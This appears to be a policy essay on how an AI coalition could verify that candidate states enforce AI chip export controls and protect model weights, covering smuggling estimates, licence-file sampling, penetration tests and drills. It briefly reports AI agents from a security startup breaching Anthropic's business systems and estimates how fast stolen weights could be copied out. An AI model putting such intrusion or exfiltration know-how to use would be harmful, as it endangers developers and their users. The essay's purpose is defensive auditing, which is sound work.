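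The Institute for Science and International Security, a non-profit that works mainly on nuclear proliferation, also tries to assess enforcement. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) ranks national controls on trade in sensitive goods. This fourth edition covers 200 countries with 104 indicators in five areas: international commitments, legislation, the ability to detect sensitive trade, the ability to stop the financing of weapons programmes, and the adequacy of enforcement (summarised by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso).

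The separate enforcement score is an advantage over the matrices. But 104 indicators for 200 countries make 20,800 entries, which are unlikely to have come from visits to licensing offices. A reviewer should probably use the index to decide which states need a closer look, and read the enforcement score separately from the overall rank, which mixes law and practice much as the Commission's grades do. The index appeared in June 2024, before Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chips. It also covers sensitive goods in general, so a high enforcement score may reflect customs officers who are good at spotting centrifuge parts but have never seen an AI server.

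The Wassenaar Arrangement already makes enforcement a condition of entry, at least on paper. Its 42 member states coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. By its own description, an applicant must produce or export arms or industrial equipment, follow non-proliferation policies, and "maintain fully effective export controls". According to a summary published by the WTO, members also consider whether the applicant has used the group's control lists.

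"Fully effective" is a demanding standard, but the criteria don't define it or provide a way to measure it. Members decide by consensus, so admission shows that no member objected, not that anyone tested the licensing office. The group may also matter less for new technology than it once did. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by a Stockholm research institute, describes agreed controls as under significant strain and states as increasingly acting alone or through other frameworks.

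### How many chips get through

Researchers have used several methods to estimate how many AI chips reach China in breach of US controls. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases and presented the result as a distribution of possible outcomes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines alleged diversions with evidence on the market for smuggled chips inside China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' trade statistics. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual shipments in trade and company records.

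| Source | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | From 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips; median about 140,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents; median 660,000 |
| Juniewicz | 2024–25 | More than $3 billion of servers, through Malaysia alone |
| C4ADS | 2023–25 | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's median estimate would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

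The lowest figure is compatible with the highest ones because C4ADS counted only shipments it could identify, while the others tried to allow for undetected smuggling. That allowance is the weakest part of the estimates. Epoch AI started with alleged diversions reported in indictments and the press, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then guessed what share of all diversion comes to light. Its median guess was 25 per cent, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips. If investigators knew of 100,000 smuggled chips, that range would put the total anywhere from 125,000 to a million.

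Two cases also make up about 90% of Epoch AI's list, and most of the allegations on it are unproven. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate by multiplying the number of Chinese resellers by the number of chips each might sell. The medians were fairly close, at 530,000 based on diversion and 700,000 based on resale. This is some reassurance, but the two estimates are not fully independent because a few cases provided evidence for both. The agreement with CNAS is weaker evidence still, because Epoch AI adopted many of CNAS's assumptions about resellers.

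The figures are good enough to show that chips are smuggled on a large scale, but they are of little use for judging a particular candidate. A national total for China doesn't show which states the chips passed through, and some of those states may enforce their laws conscientiously.

### What governments have enacted and enforced

In the United States, the public record consists largely of criminal cases. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five federal prosecutions with 14 defendants. The prosecutions have produced guilty pleas, some judgments, and one ruling that excluded key evidence. In October 2026, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than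 $300 Million* (2026).

More prosecutions could mean better enforcement or more smuggling. They at least show that the enforcement office is active, but not that licensing is careful. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to a Chinese company whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's blacklist.

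The United States also had a chip rule that it never enforced, as the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, acknowledges. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. In May 2025 the department announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until November 2026. The agency had been open about this, so it was not paper compliance in the usual sense. Still, a foreign reviewer who read only the regulations in early 2026 would have badly misunderstood American policy.

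Leaving that rule unenforced may have weakened another. Chip factories had to presume that advanced chips needed an export licence unless they had carried out certain checks on the customer. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this safeguard lost its force when the government stopped applying the worldwide licence requirement it depended on (summarised in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). Warren is a leading opponent of the administration, but the agency's November rule did tighten the factories' obligations. A reviewer comparing laws article by article would have found both rules in place and missed the problem.

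In Taiwan, by contrast, prosecutors acted despite a gap in the law. In August 2026 they charged nine people over 130 AI servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China. Authorities seized the other 56 at the border. Breaking US chip controls is not itself a crime in Taiwan (Mills, 2026, *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan*), so prosecutors had to use other offences, such as breach of trust. A reviewer who read only statutes would have underrated Taiwan's enforcement. Reviewers could still reasonably ask Taiwan to make violating the controls a crime, since breach of trust may not fit the next case.

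Under American pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits in 2025 to ship AI chips of US origin. That March, before the requirement took effect, its trade minister had said that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that a task force would tighten the regulations (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 falsely declared servers, worth 52.9 million ringgit, that were due to leave without the required permit, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another seizure there in October.

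The seizures are good evidence that Malaysian officers apply the rule at least some of the time, but it is harder to say how often. Together, the two shipments were worth less than 1 per cent of what Juniewicz's comparison suggests went through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, although most of that period came before the permit rule. Officials have also withheld the buyer and destination of the October shipment (Popular AI, 2026, *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*). They may have sound reasons while an investigation is open. A reviewer should ask in a year or two whether anyone was charged.

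Most of the recent public evidence on Singapore and the Gulf states concerns US government actions. Singapore's government said it was reviewing the November rule (EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026)). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of the US Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion with ties to Singapore. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that US licensing decisions in late 2025 cleared the way for large installations of advanced chips in the Middle East. A US licence is evidence of trust or commercial interest, but it doesn't show how Gulf customs officers would handle a suspicious shipment.

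There are hardly any public figures on how many officers these governments assign to chips, or on how many end-use checks they make. An end-use check is a visit to confirm that a controlled item is at the place and with the user named in the export licence. A reviewer should ask for both figures and compare them with the workload. If the invented state's two officers received 4,000 applications in three years, each would have to decide about three every working day, which would leave no time to visit buyers.

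### Does access to chips depend on enforcement?

No current chip agreement or coalition is known to test a state's enforcement before admitting it. The closest thing is a threat in the US rule of November 2026, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. The law firm Foley reads the US national security strategy of 2025 as linking technology sharing more closely to partners' alignment with American export controls. Alignment could mean little more than copying the list of controlled goods, whereas the bureau's threat concerns what a country does about evasion.

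Unlike the EU, which can grant membership only once, a chip supplier can keep rewarding enforcement indefinitely, because countries that want to stay near the front in AI need new chips every year or two. But the supplier may be reluctant to lose the sales. The US rule also exempts American buyers whose suppliers report the shipments, so an American cloud company could keep importing chips for its data centres in a country whose own officials did nothing to stop evasion. And because a single government decides what counts as tolerating evasion, other countries may suspect that a trade dispute could affect its decision.

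### Five tests and what each would miss

A review body could start examining practice directly by taking a sample of licence files, hiding the original decisions, and asking experienced licensing officers from other states to decide the cases again. Two officers should decide each case separately, because their disagreements would show how much of the difference from the original decision is ordinary professional judgement. They should use only information that the original officer had or could have found at the time.

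They should also check facts outside the application. In the case Mills describes, a second officer who saw only the application might also have approved it, but one who looked up the owners or sent a colleague to the Beijing office might not have. A file can also contain papers that only look valid, as prosecutors allege in one of the American cases, so the officer may have applied the law properly and been deceived. The biggest omission from a review of files is any shipment for which nobody applied, because it has no file.

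Tracing cases to their outcome is slower but can reveal problems even when the original decision was good. Reviewers would check whether the goods in every refused application left the country anyway, perhaps after the buyer applied again under another name. They would also follow investigations from the first report to the final judgment and ask who closed any that stopped early. In the invented state, which has no such cases, they could start from press reports, as the OECD's examiners do, or from other governments' warnings.

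Chip cases can take as long as corruption cases to reach a final judgment. The indictment over Super Micro servers, the largest chip case so far, concerns shipments in 2025. A co-founder who has pleaded not guilty is not due in court until May 2027, and the court will sentence another defendant, who pleaded guilty, that September.

Trade statistics can reveal shipments that have no licence file. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Comparing the two countries' records works because an exporter breaking Malaysian or American rules has a reason to mislead customs officers at departure, while the importer has less to hide because selling the chips is legal in China.

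Partner statistics often disagree even without smuggling. If a server goes from Malaysia to China by way of Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. The two may also value or classify the goods differently. A reviewer could check for this by making the same comparison for ordinary goods that there is little reason to smuggle, such as office furniture. If those figures disagree just as badly, the gap for servers is much weaker evidence of smuggling. The test would miss chips that both sides misdeclare, and trade between states that publish only broad categories.

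One country's import figures are even harder to interpret on their own. Taiwan exported almost $1.9 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, 366 per cent more than a year earlier. Tom's Hardware suggested that Malaysia might be building data centres or might be a conduit for chips going elsewhere. Somebody has to visit the data centres to find out which explanation is right.

Counting chips at declared sites would help test whether export controls are enforced. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is a good reason to ask questions but doesn't prove smuggling. The missing processors could be in a warehouse or on their way to a new site, and Epoch AI's model allows for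 the possibility that none went to China.

A complete count can also mislead. US prosecutors allege that inspectors in one case counted 2,107 servers that were non-working dummies, after the real equipment had gone to China. Reviewers should therefore choose the site and date themselves, bring their own technicians, and confirm that randomly selected machines run and match the manufacturer's records. If a tenth of the chips at a site were missing or fake, a random check of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

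Even if every chip is genuine and in its place, a customer in another country may be using it over the internet. Epoch AI's estimates leave out remote access because US rules generally allowed it at the time. Since November 2026 the United States has required a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), this is likely to hurt companies that train their models in Malaysia and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 H100s, a small part of a large data centre. An inspector could not detect this remote use by walking past the racks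 and would need the customer contracts and usage records.

Test applications, sent with the government's consent, are the most direct check on the licensing officers. They would miss favours to exporters whom the officers know, and everything that should happen after approval. Testers have to stop once they get a licence, so they would not learn whether anyone would have carried out an end-use check.

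### How many files to read

Suppose even a sound licensing office mishandles 1 per cent of its files, and a weak one mishandles 10 per cent. An officer mishandles a file by approving an application the law required them to refuse, or refusing one it required them to approve. Reviewers read 25 randomly chosen files and fail the state if they find a single error.

The chance that 25 files from the weak office contain no error is 0.9 to the power of 25, or about 0.07, so q in the incentives formula, the chance that the review fails that state, is 0.93. For the sound office, the chance of a clean sample is 0.99 to the power of 25, or about 0.78, so f, the chance of failing a sound state, is 0.22. This makes q − f 0.71, just below the 0.75 needed to make applying the law the better choice in the earlier example with a doubtful promise of membership.

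Reviewers can do better by reading more files and forgiving a few errors. If an office mishandles a share e of its files, and the review allows up to k errors in n files, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) eⁱ (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i files from n.

| Files read | Errors allowed | q (10% mishandled) | f (1% mishandled) | q − f |
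|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

Five more files, with one error permitted, are enough to clear 0.75, and 60 files clear it comfortably. If two people each spent half a day on every file, the larger review would take 60 person-days, a small amount of work for a decision that may affect other members for decades.

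The result depends on how many files the weak office mishandles. If it mishandled 5 per cent of them, the 60-file review would catch it only 58 per cent of the time. Reading 150 files and allowing three errors would bring q, the chance of catching it, back to 0.95, with f at about 0.06.

If reviewers wrongly marked even 2 per cent of correct decisions as errors, the 60-file review would fail about 27 per cent of sound states, and q − f would drop to 0.71. A third expert should therefore check each apparent error, and the ministry should have a chance to explain it before it counts.

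These figures hold only if the reviewers draw the sample themselves, at random. A weak office with 4,000 files has 3,600 good ones, so a ministry that chose the 60 could easily pass. Even if the ministry could remove only half of the 400 bad files before the draw, q would fall from 0.95 to about 0.62, and the gap would again be too small. If reviewers instead picked files that caught their attention, they could not infer anything definite about the rest from the error rate in those files.

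A simple random sample still works badly when few applications should be refused. The invented state's officers approve everything. If a tenth of the applications should have been refused, they wrongly approve 10 per cent of files, and the review will probably catch them. If only one in a hundred should have been refused, their error rate is 1 per cent, the same as the sound office's, even though they may not have read any of the applications. Reviewers could also check the work behind each decision, such as whether the officer looked up who owned the buyer. They would need only a handful of files to spot an office that always skipped this step.

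An overall error rate can also hide favouritism. Suppose 80 of the 4,000 applications came from firms with friends in the government, and officers wrongly approved all 80 but decided every other application correctly. The overall error rate would be 2 per cent, and the 60-file review would fail the state only about 12 per cent of the time. Reviewers should therefore divide the register into groups and take a random sample from each. The groups could include very large orders, newly founded buyers, destinations known for transit and firms with political connections. In this example, even five files from the connected firms would reveal the pattern.

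The sample also has to come from a complete register of applications. To check that the ministry's register is complete, reviewers could pick chip shipments at random from a customs list and look for the matching licences. They could also ask exporters for the reference numbers of their applications, including withdrawn ones, and check that the register contains them. In a small state with eleven applications, reviewers should read them all.

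## Testing whether a state's AI security works

Counting chips can reveal that one has been smuggled out, but not that someone has copied an AI model, because the original stays in place. The main thing to protect is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without its developer's permission. A candidate state could therefore have strict security laws and account for every chip while a foreign intelligence service was already using its best model.

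### What a state can enact and what has to work

A parliament can pass a law requiring firms to protect model weights, but engineers, guards and supervisors have to carry it out. The table pairs some likely legal duties with the results they are meant to produce.

| What the state can enact | What has to work | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and data centres must limit access to weights | Few people can copy them, and former staff can't | Try to reach them from an ordinary employee's account |
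| Firms must vet staff | Vetting identifies people who shouldn't have access | Read a sample of vetting files, including refusals |
| Firms must monitor their systems | Somebody notices an intruder and acts | Break in with permission and time the response |
| Firms must report incidents | The supervisor hears quickly and does something useful | Run an unannounced drill |
| Firms must repair faults | The same attack no longer works | Repeat the attack |

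Suppose the invented state copies a model AI security law, and its only AI developer reports no incidents for two years. The developer may have had no intrusions, or it may have failed to detect them. Its record is weak evidence of security until a reviewer knows how well the developer detects intrusions.

Private firms own most of these systems, so the review has to test both the firms and the state's supervision of them. A developer may protect its weights well because it fears its competitors, even if the supervisor never visits. Other members would then be relying on the firm's self-interest, which might not extend to protecting a partner's model. Conversely, a firm may still be insecure under a good supervisor, because the supervisor found serious faults only last month.

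*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, examines American security rules in sectors such as health care, nuclear power and defence. It describes several supervisors that lacked the means to do their job. The office that enforces privacy and security rules for health records lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. A programme that approves cloud services for government use was so slow that some agencies used unapproved services. A reviewer could still read the 18 detailed security standards for chemical plants, but the government can no longer enforce them because the legal authority behind them expired in 2023.

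The strictest of the four options Mitch and colleagues describe for AI developers is a government supervisor that inspects firms and runs its own penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. The researchers expect this option to give the best security and impose the greatest burden on industry, a judgement based on case studies and 17 interviews. They could not conclude which existing system works best because there was too little public data on how secure firms actually were.

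### Secure against whom?

Most current measures of AI security go back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It also defines five security levels, based on which attackers a developer could probably keep out.

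| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A government that uses these levels has to specify which attackers a "secure" firm can withstand. The report also suggests measures that would roughly achieve each level, but a firm could treat these as another checklist.

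Researchers and officials have since extended the levels and begun turning them into standards. RAND has defined a parallel set for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The SL5 Task Force is writing a standard for level 5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group as a collaboration of more than 50 participants from AI labs, data centres, chip suppliers and national security. The standard's first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and other things firms must plan years ahead if they want the option of reaching level 5 by 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for level 5 data centres that run trained models, with parts of the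 system strictly separated and some one-way data connections.

None of this is yet a settled standard that an admitting body could adopt. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at the US standards agency, NIST (2026), lists talks on a RAND standard for level 3, the task force's work on level 5, and a separate government framework for data centres. NIST published a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) the same month. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations.

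Some duties may also be easier to enact than to carry out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods that work in ordinary company networks may not handle the volume of data in an AI data centre. A state could therefore pass in good faith a law requiring continuous monitoring that proves unworkable.

Live tests can more easily disprove a claim to a high security level than confirm it. If ten hired testers reach the weights in a month, the firm is not at level 5. If they fail, a state with far more people, money and secret techniques might still succeed. For levels 4 and 5, reviewers would also need to examine how the system was designed and built, probably with help from members' intelligence agencies.

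### What certificates show

Self-certification has a poor record in the American cases. The US health department at first largely let health organisations assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The defence department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until auditors checked some of them in 2019 and found missing login protections and badly managed vulnerabilities. The department now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment.

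Outside certifiers can be lax too. Online shops that take payment cards must fill in a questionnaire and pass a remote security scan every quarter, but generally only large ones need an on-site audit. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built a fake shop with 35 security flaws that they could switch on and off, 29 of which were within the scope of a remote scan. They then ordered scans from six services that charged between about $250 and $2,995 a year.

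All six services certified the fake shop while it still had major flaws. Some certified it even after detecting a problem that should have failed it automatically, such as a database that anyone could reach from the internet. The researchers also ran a light scan of 1,203 real shops and found that 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. They didn't test on-site audits, which may be stricter. Still, an admitting body that accepts certificates should test the certifiers, and the fake shop is a good model for such a test.

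Checklists may still prevent many ordinary attacks. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have five basic kinds of protection, including firewalls, limits on user accounts and prompt software updates. The basic certificate requires a self-assessment, which a certifier checks, and the "Plus" version adds independent testing. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites a 2015 study in which these protections dealt with 99 per cent of the internet vulnerabilities examined, while none were dealt with when the protections were absent. This is strong evidence that the protections work when an organisation really has them.

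The evaluation surveyed 606 current and former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Of the users, 82 per cent were confident that the protections worked against common threats. The evaluators did not try to measure whether certified organisations suffered fewer successful attacks, because these may be rare and victims may hide them. Users were more worried about attacks than the other group, scoring 5.8 out of 10 against 3.7. The certificate may have made them more aware of the danger, or worried organisations may have been more likely to apply.

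Cyber insurance claims are a more direct measure. Certified organisations are 92 per cent less likely to make one, according to data from the insurer that provides the certificate's free cover, cited by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Careful organisations probably seek certificates more often, so the scheme probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Claims data would also miss the theft that matters most here, because a developer that never notices its model has been copied won't make a claim.

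A simple comparison of firms can make security measures look useless, because many firms invest in them only after a breach. Researchers who surveyed Israeli firms therefore used the firms' answers about a government cybersecurity directive to try to isolate differences in security that did not result from earlier attacks. They found that adopting more protections reduced the chance of a breach. An early version of the study, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022), also criticizes popular security frameworks for leading firms to measure their compliance instead of their security.

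These findings are compatible because basic protections work, but a certificate is imperfect evidence that a firm has them. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), the insurance broker Marsh found that firms now differ more in how well they apply basic protections than in whether they have them. An admitting body could sensibly require something like Cyber Essentials Plus from a developer's smaller suppliers, but it would be far too little for the developer itself because the scheme does not address advanced, targeted attacks.

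### Simulated attacks on banks

Britain's financial regulators have tested important banks and other financial firms with simulated attacks since 2014, under a programme called CBEST. Specialists first study who might attack a particular firm and how. Testers then imitate those attackers on the firm's live systems. In 2025, the attackers they most often imitated included state hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders.

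The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 of these tests, in which the testers used 469 successful tactics, about 36 per test. They found passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders, systems without the latest security updates, and helpdesks that barely checked who was calling. Some firms' monitoring was too poorly tuned to catch an attack early. The Bank doesn't report how many tactics failed or how often the testers reached their final target, so the 469 successes can't be used to calculate how often the firms' defences failed.

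The firms also assessed their own ability to gather and use intelligence about threats, and on average scored themselves above their targets in every category. This doesn't directly contradict the test results, because understanding attackers is different from stopping them. But a reviewer who had only the self-assessments would have formed a much better impression of the firms than the testers did.

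American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that poor updating and weak access controls persist even in some of the world's most heavily regulated institutions. Testing alone evidently doesn't get every weakness repaired, though the published summaries don't show whether the same firms repeated the same mistakes. The Bank of England now urges firms to check, after installing a repair, that it has reduced their exposure.

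The EU has a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank and national central banks introduced in 2018. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms that supervisors select to undergo such tests, normally on live systems and at least once every three years. CBEST and TIBER-EU keep individual firms' results confidential, so outsiders can't compare individual banks or different countries' banks.

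### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose licensing the GAO tested with false applications, runs its own mock attacks on nuclear plants. It inspects each plant every three years, usually with two exercises. Inspectors first walk round the site, study where the guards stand, and work through possible attacks on a model of the plant. They then design attacks on the plant's likely weaknesses, with help from US special forces.

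In the exercise, a mock force with simulated weapons tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. A separate team of guards protects the plant from real attackers during the exercise.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the results for 2025, which also cover one fuel facility. Of 33 exercises, the commission judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. A marginal result means that the attackers "destroyed" part of a set of vital equipment, but the guards stopped them from destroying all of it. Since 2018, between zero and two exercises a year have been ineffective.

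The commission rated the findings from all those ineffective exercises "Green", its label for very low security significance. The confidential details may justify these ratings, but a reader who saw only the colour would not know that the guards had failed to carry out their protective strategy effectively. An admitting body should ask for the result of each exercise as well as the regulator's rating.

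The nuclear results look much better than the banks', partly because the two programmes measure different things. A bank's testers record each tactic that works along the way, whereas the nuclear exercise mainly tests whether the guards protected the vital equipment, so a mock force might get through the outer fence and still lose. For an AI developer, the comparable questions are whether the testers could copy the weights and whether anyone would have stopped them in time.

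### A practice test for a candidate

The test could be run on the developer's live systems. The developer would put a dummy file, as large as its real weights and protected in the same way, where a thief would expect to find the real weights. The testers would start with an ordinary employee's account, since a determined attacker can probably get one eventually, and try to copy the dummy.

Reviewers should record how far the testers got, how soon somebody noticed, and how long the firm took to shut them out. They shouldn't fail a firm merely because the testers got in. If skilled testers can enter nearly every firm, that rule would fail honest states about as often as states that comply only on paper.

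They can compare that response time with the time a thief would need. If the weights take up S bits and data can leave the building at r bits per second, copying them takes S/r seconds. For an invented model of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, the times are:

| Fastest rate at which data can leave | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
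| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |

Suppose an alert goes out within an hour of the testers starting to copy the file, but nobody reads it for three days. By then, the testers would have about a third of the file at the slowest rate and all of it at either of the two faster rates. The same monitoring law and slow staff can therefore produce very different results, depending on the copying rate. The calculation doesn't cover an employee who walks out with a disk, so the reviewers would need to test searches and physical locks separately.

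The exercise should also include ordinary business software and suppliers. In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic replied that the agents had reached only limited internal information, and no model weights or source code, according to *EEUU* (Crónica Viva, 2026). Reviewers would want to know whether a similar route into the candidate's firms would expose more than that.

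Reviewers must also decide which copy of a model to test. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that the same model can underpin many systems with different risks. A developer might guard its own copy well but keep another at a cloud company with poor security. Some candidates will have no leading developer, only data centres that run other countries' models, and the test would take place there.

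**Checking that recorded faults were repaired.** Reviewers would take a random sample of the faults the state's supervisor recorded, using the same precautions as for licence files, and have the testers retest each one. If the supervisor closed a case because the firm emailed a new policy document, the old attack may still work. The testers should also try the attack on similar machines elsewhere in the firm, in case engineers repaired only the one the inspector saw.

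Comparing the supervisor's records with the results of the live exercise would help explain a failure. Suppose the testers exploit ten weaknesses. If the supervisor had recorded only one, its inspectors may lack the skills or access to find such faults. If it had recorded eight and the firm had repaired none, the inspectors are competent but the firm is ignoring them. Reviewers should then ask why nobody imposed a penalty.

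In an **unannounced incident drill**, the reviewers would plant harmless signs of a theft, perhaps at two in the morning on a public holiday, with the help of a few people in the firm and the government. They would record how long the firm took to notice, whom its staff called, and whether they told the supervisor before the legal deadline. They would also watch what the supervisor did next. For example, if the thief seemed to have exploited a flaw in common software, a good supervisor would warn other developers who used that software.

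Financial regulators already run exercises in responding to disruptions. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) summarises British findings on how firms' decisions during an incident can affect the stability of the financial system. An AI drill should similarly examine decisions, such as who has authority to disconnect a data centre that thousands of customers are using.

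The three tests can give different results. A firm may do well in the exercise while the supervisor fails to respond to the drill. The admitting body might then trust that firm with a shared model but not let the state's government vouch for other firms. If the supervisor failed only because it is short of staff, the state could get help and a second test.

### Keeping secrets from future partners

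A candidate may object that the tests would reveal its weaknesses to governments that are also its rivals. This worry is reasonable, because a detailed report would show how to break into the country's best AI developer, and a government that is a partner now may not be one in ten years.

Other programmes limit this risk by controlling who sees the results. CBEST publishes its findings in aggregate, and the nuclear commission gives Congress the details in a separate, non-public document. The admitting body could likewise receive only a short list of results, including whether the testers reached the dummy file, how many hours the firm took to respond, and what share of repairs worked. The full report would stay with the firm and its supervisor. The candidate could veto individual testers if it gave a reason, but shouldn't choose the whole team.

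Governments have some experience of sharing the work of security testing. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* says that British bank regulators can run tests jointly with foreign ones. But allied bank regulators have less reason to spy on each other than governments competing over AI do.

Secrecy also makes it harder for members to check the testers' conclusions. As a compromise, two experts from member states could read the full report inside the candidate's territory, without taking copies. The experts would still remember what they read, and attackers would learn where to look even from a bare "fail". Members could reduce both problems by waiting to receive the result until the firm has had time to repair the worst faults.

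### Advance notice

Firms and guards may prepare for a test. At the nuclear plants, inspectors visit before the mock attack and the plant assigns guards to the exercise, so the guards know an attack is coming. Even so, three exercises in 2025 fell short of effective. Failing despite such notice is strong evidence of a weakness, but passing mainly shows what the guards can do when they expect an attack.

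After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the commission plans to observe a single exercise at each plant, run by the operator. This will cost less and may encourage operators to look for their own faults. It will also make it easier for them to avoid scenarios they expect to lose, so it would be a poor model for testing a candidate that badly wants to pass.

Under TIBER-EU, only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, and the staff who defend its systems are not told. An accession review could do the same and agree on a period of, say, nine months in which an exercise might happen. Staff might be careful throughout, as with test applications, but keeping extra people on duty for nine months is expensive.

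### When a pass goes out of date

Security can weaken quickly after a test, as engineers install new software, experienced staff leave, and attackers learn new methods. A Cyber Essentials certificate lasts one year, while nuclear plants and many European banks go about three years between full tests.

Suppose a firm has no serious weakness on the day it passes, and each month after that there is a 3 per cent chance that one appears and stays. The chance that the firm still has none after n months is 0.97ⁿ, which is about 69 per cent after one year and 33 per cent after three. Nobody knows the true monthly rate for an AI developer, and good monitoring would find some of the new weaknesses. But even a modest rate makes a three-year-old pass weak evidence that the firm is secure now.

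An admitting body could put an expiry date on every pass and limit it to the systems tested. A new data centre, a change of owner or a much more valuable model would require a new test. Between full tests, reviewers could run short drills and recheck a few repairs, which would cost less and disrupt the firm less.

Repeated tests also need a consequence that members are willing to use. If members share models or chips, they could stop sending new ones to a site that failed until the testers had confirmed the repairs. This would be less clumsy than expelling a state over one badly protected data centre, and members could do it within days, without reopening the question of the state's membership.
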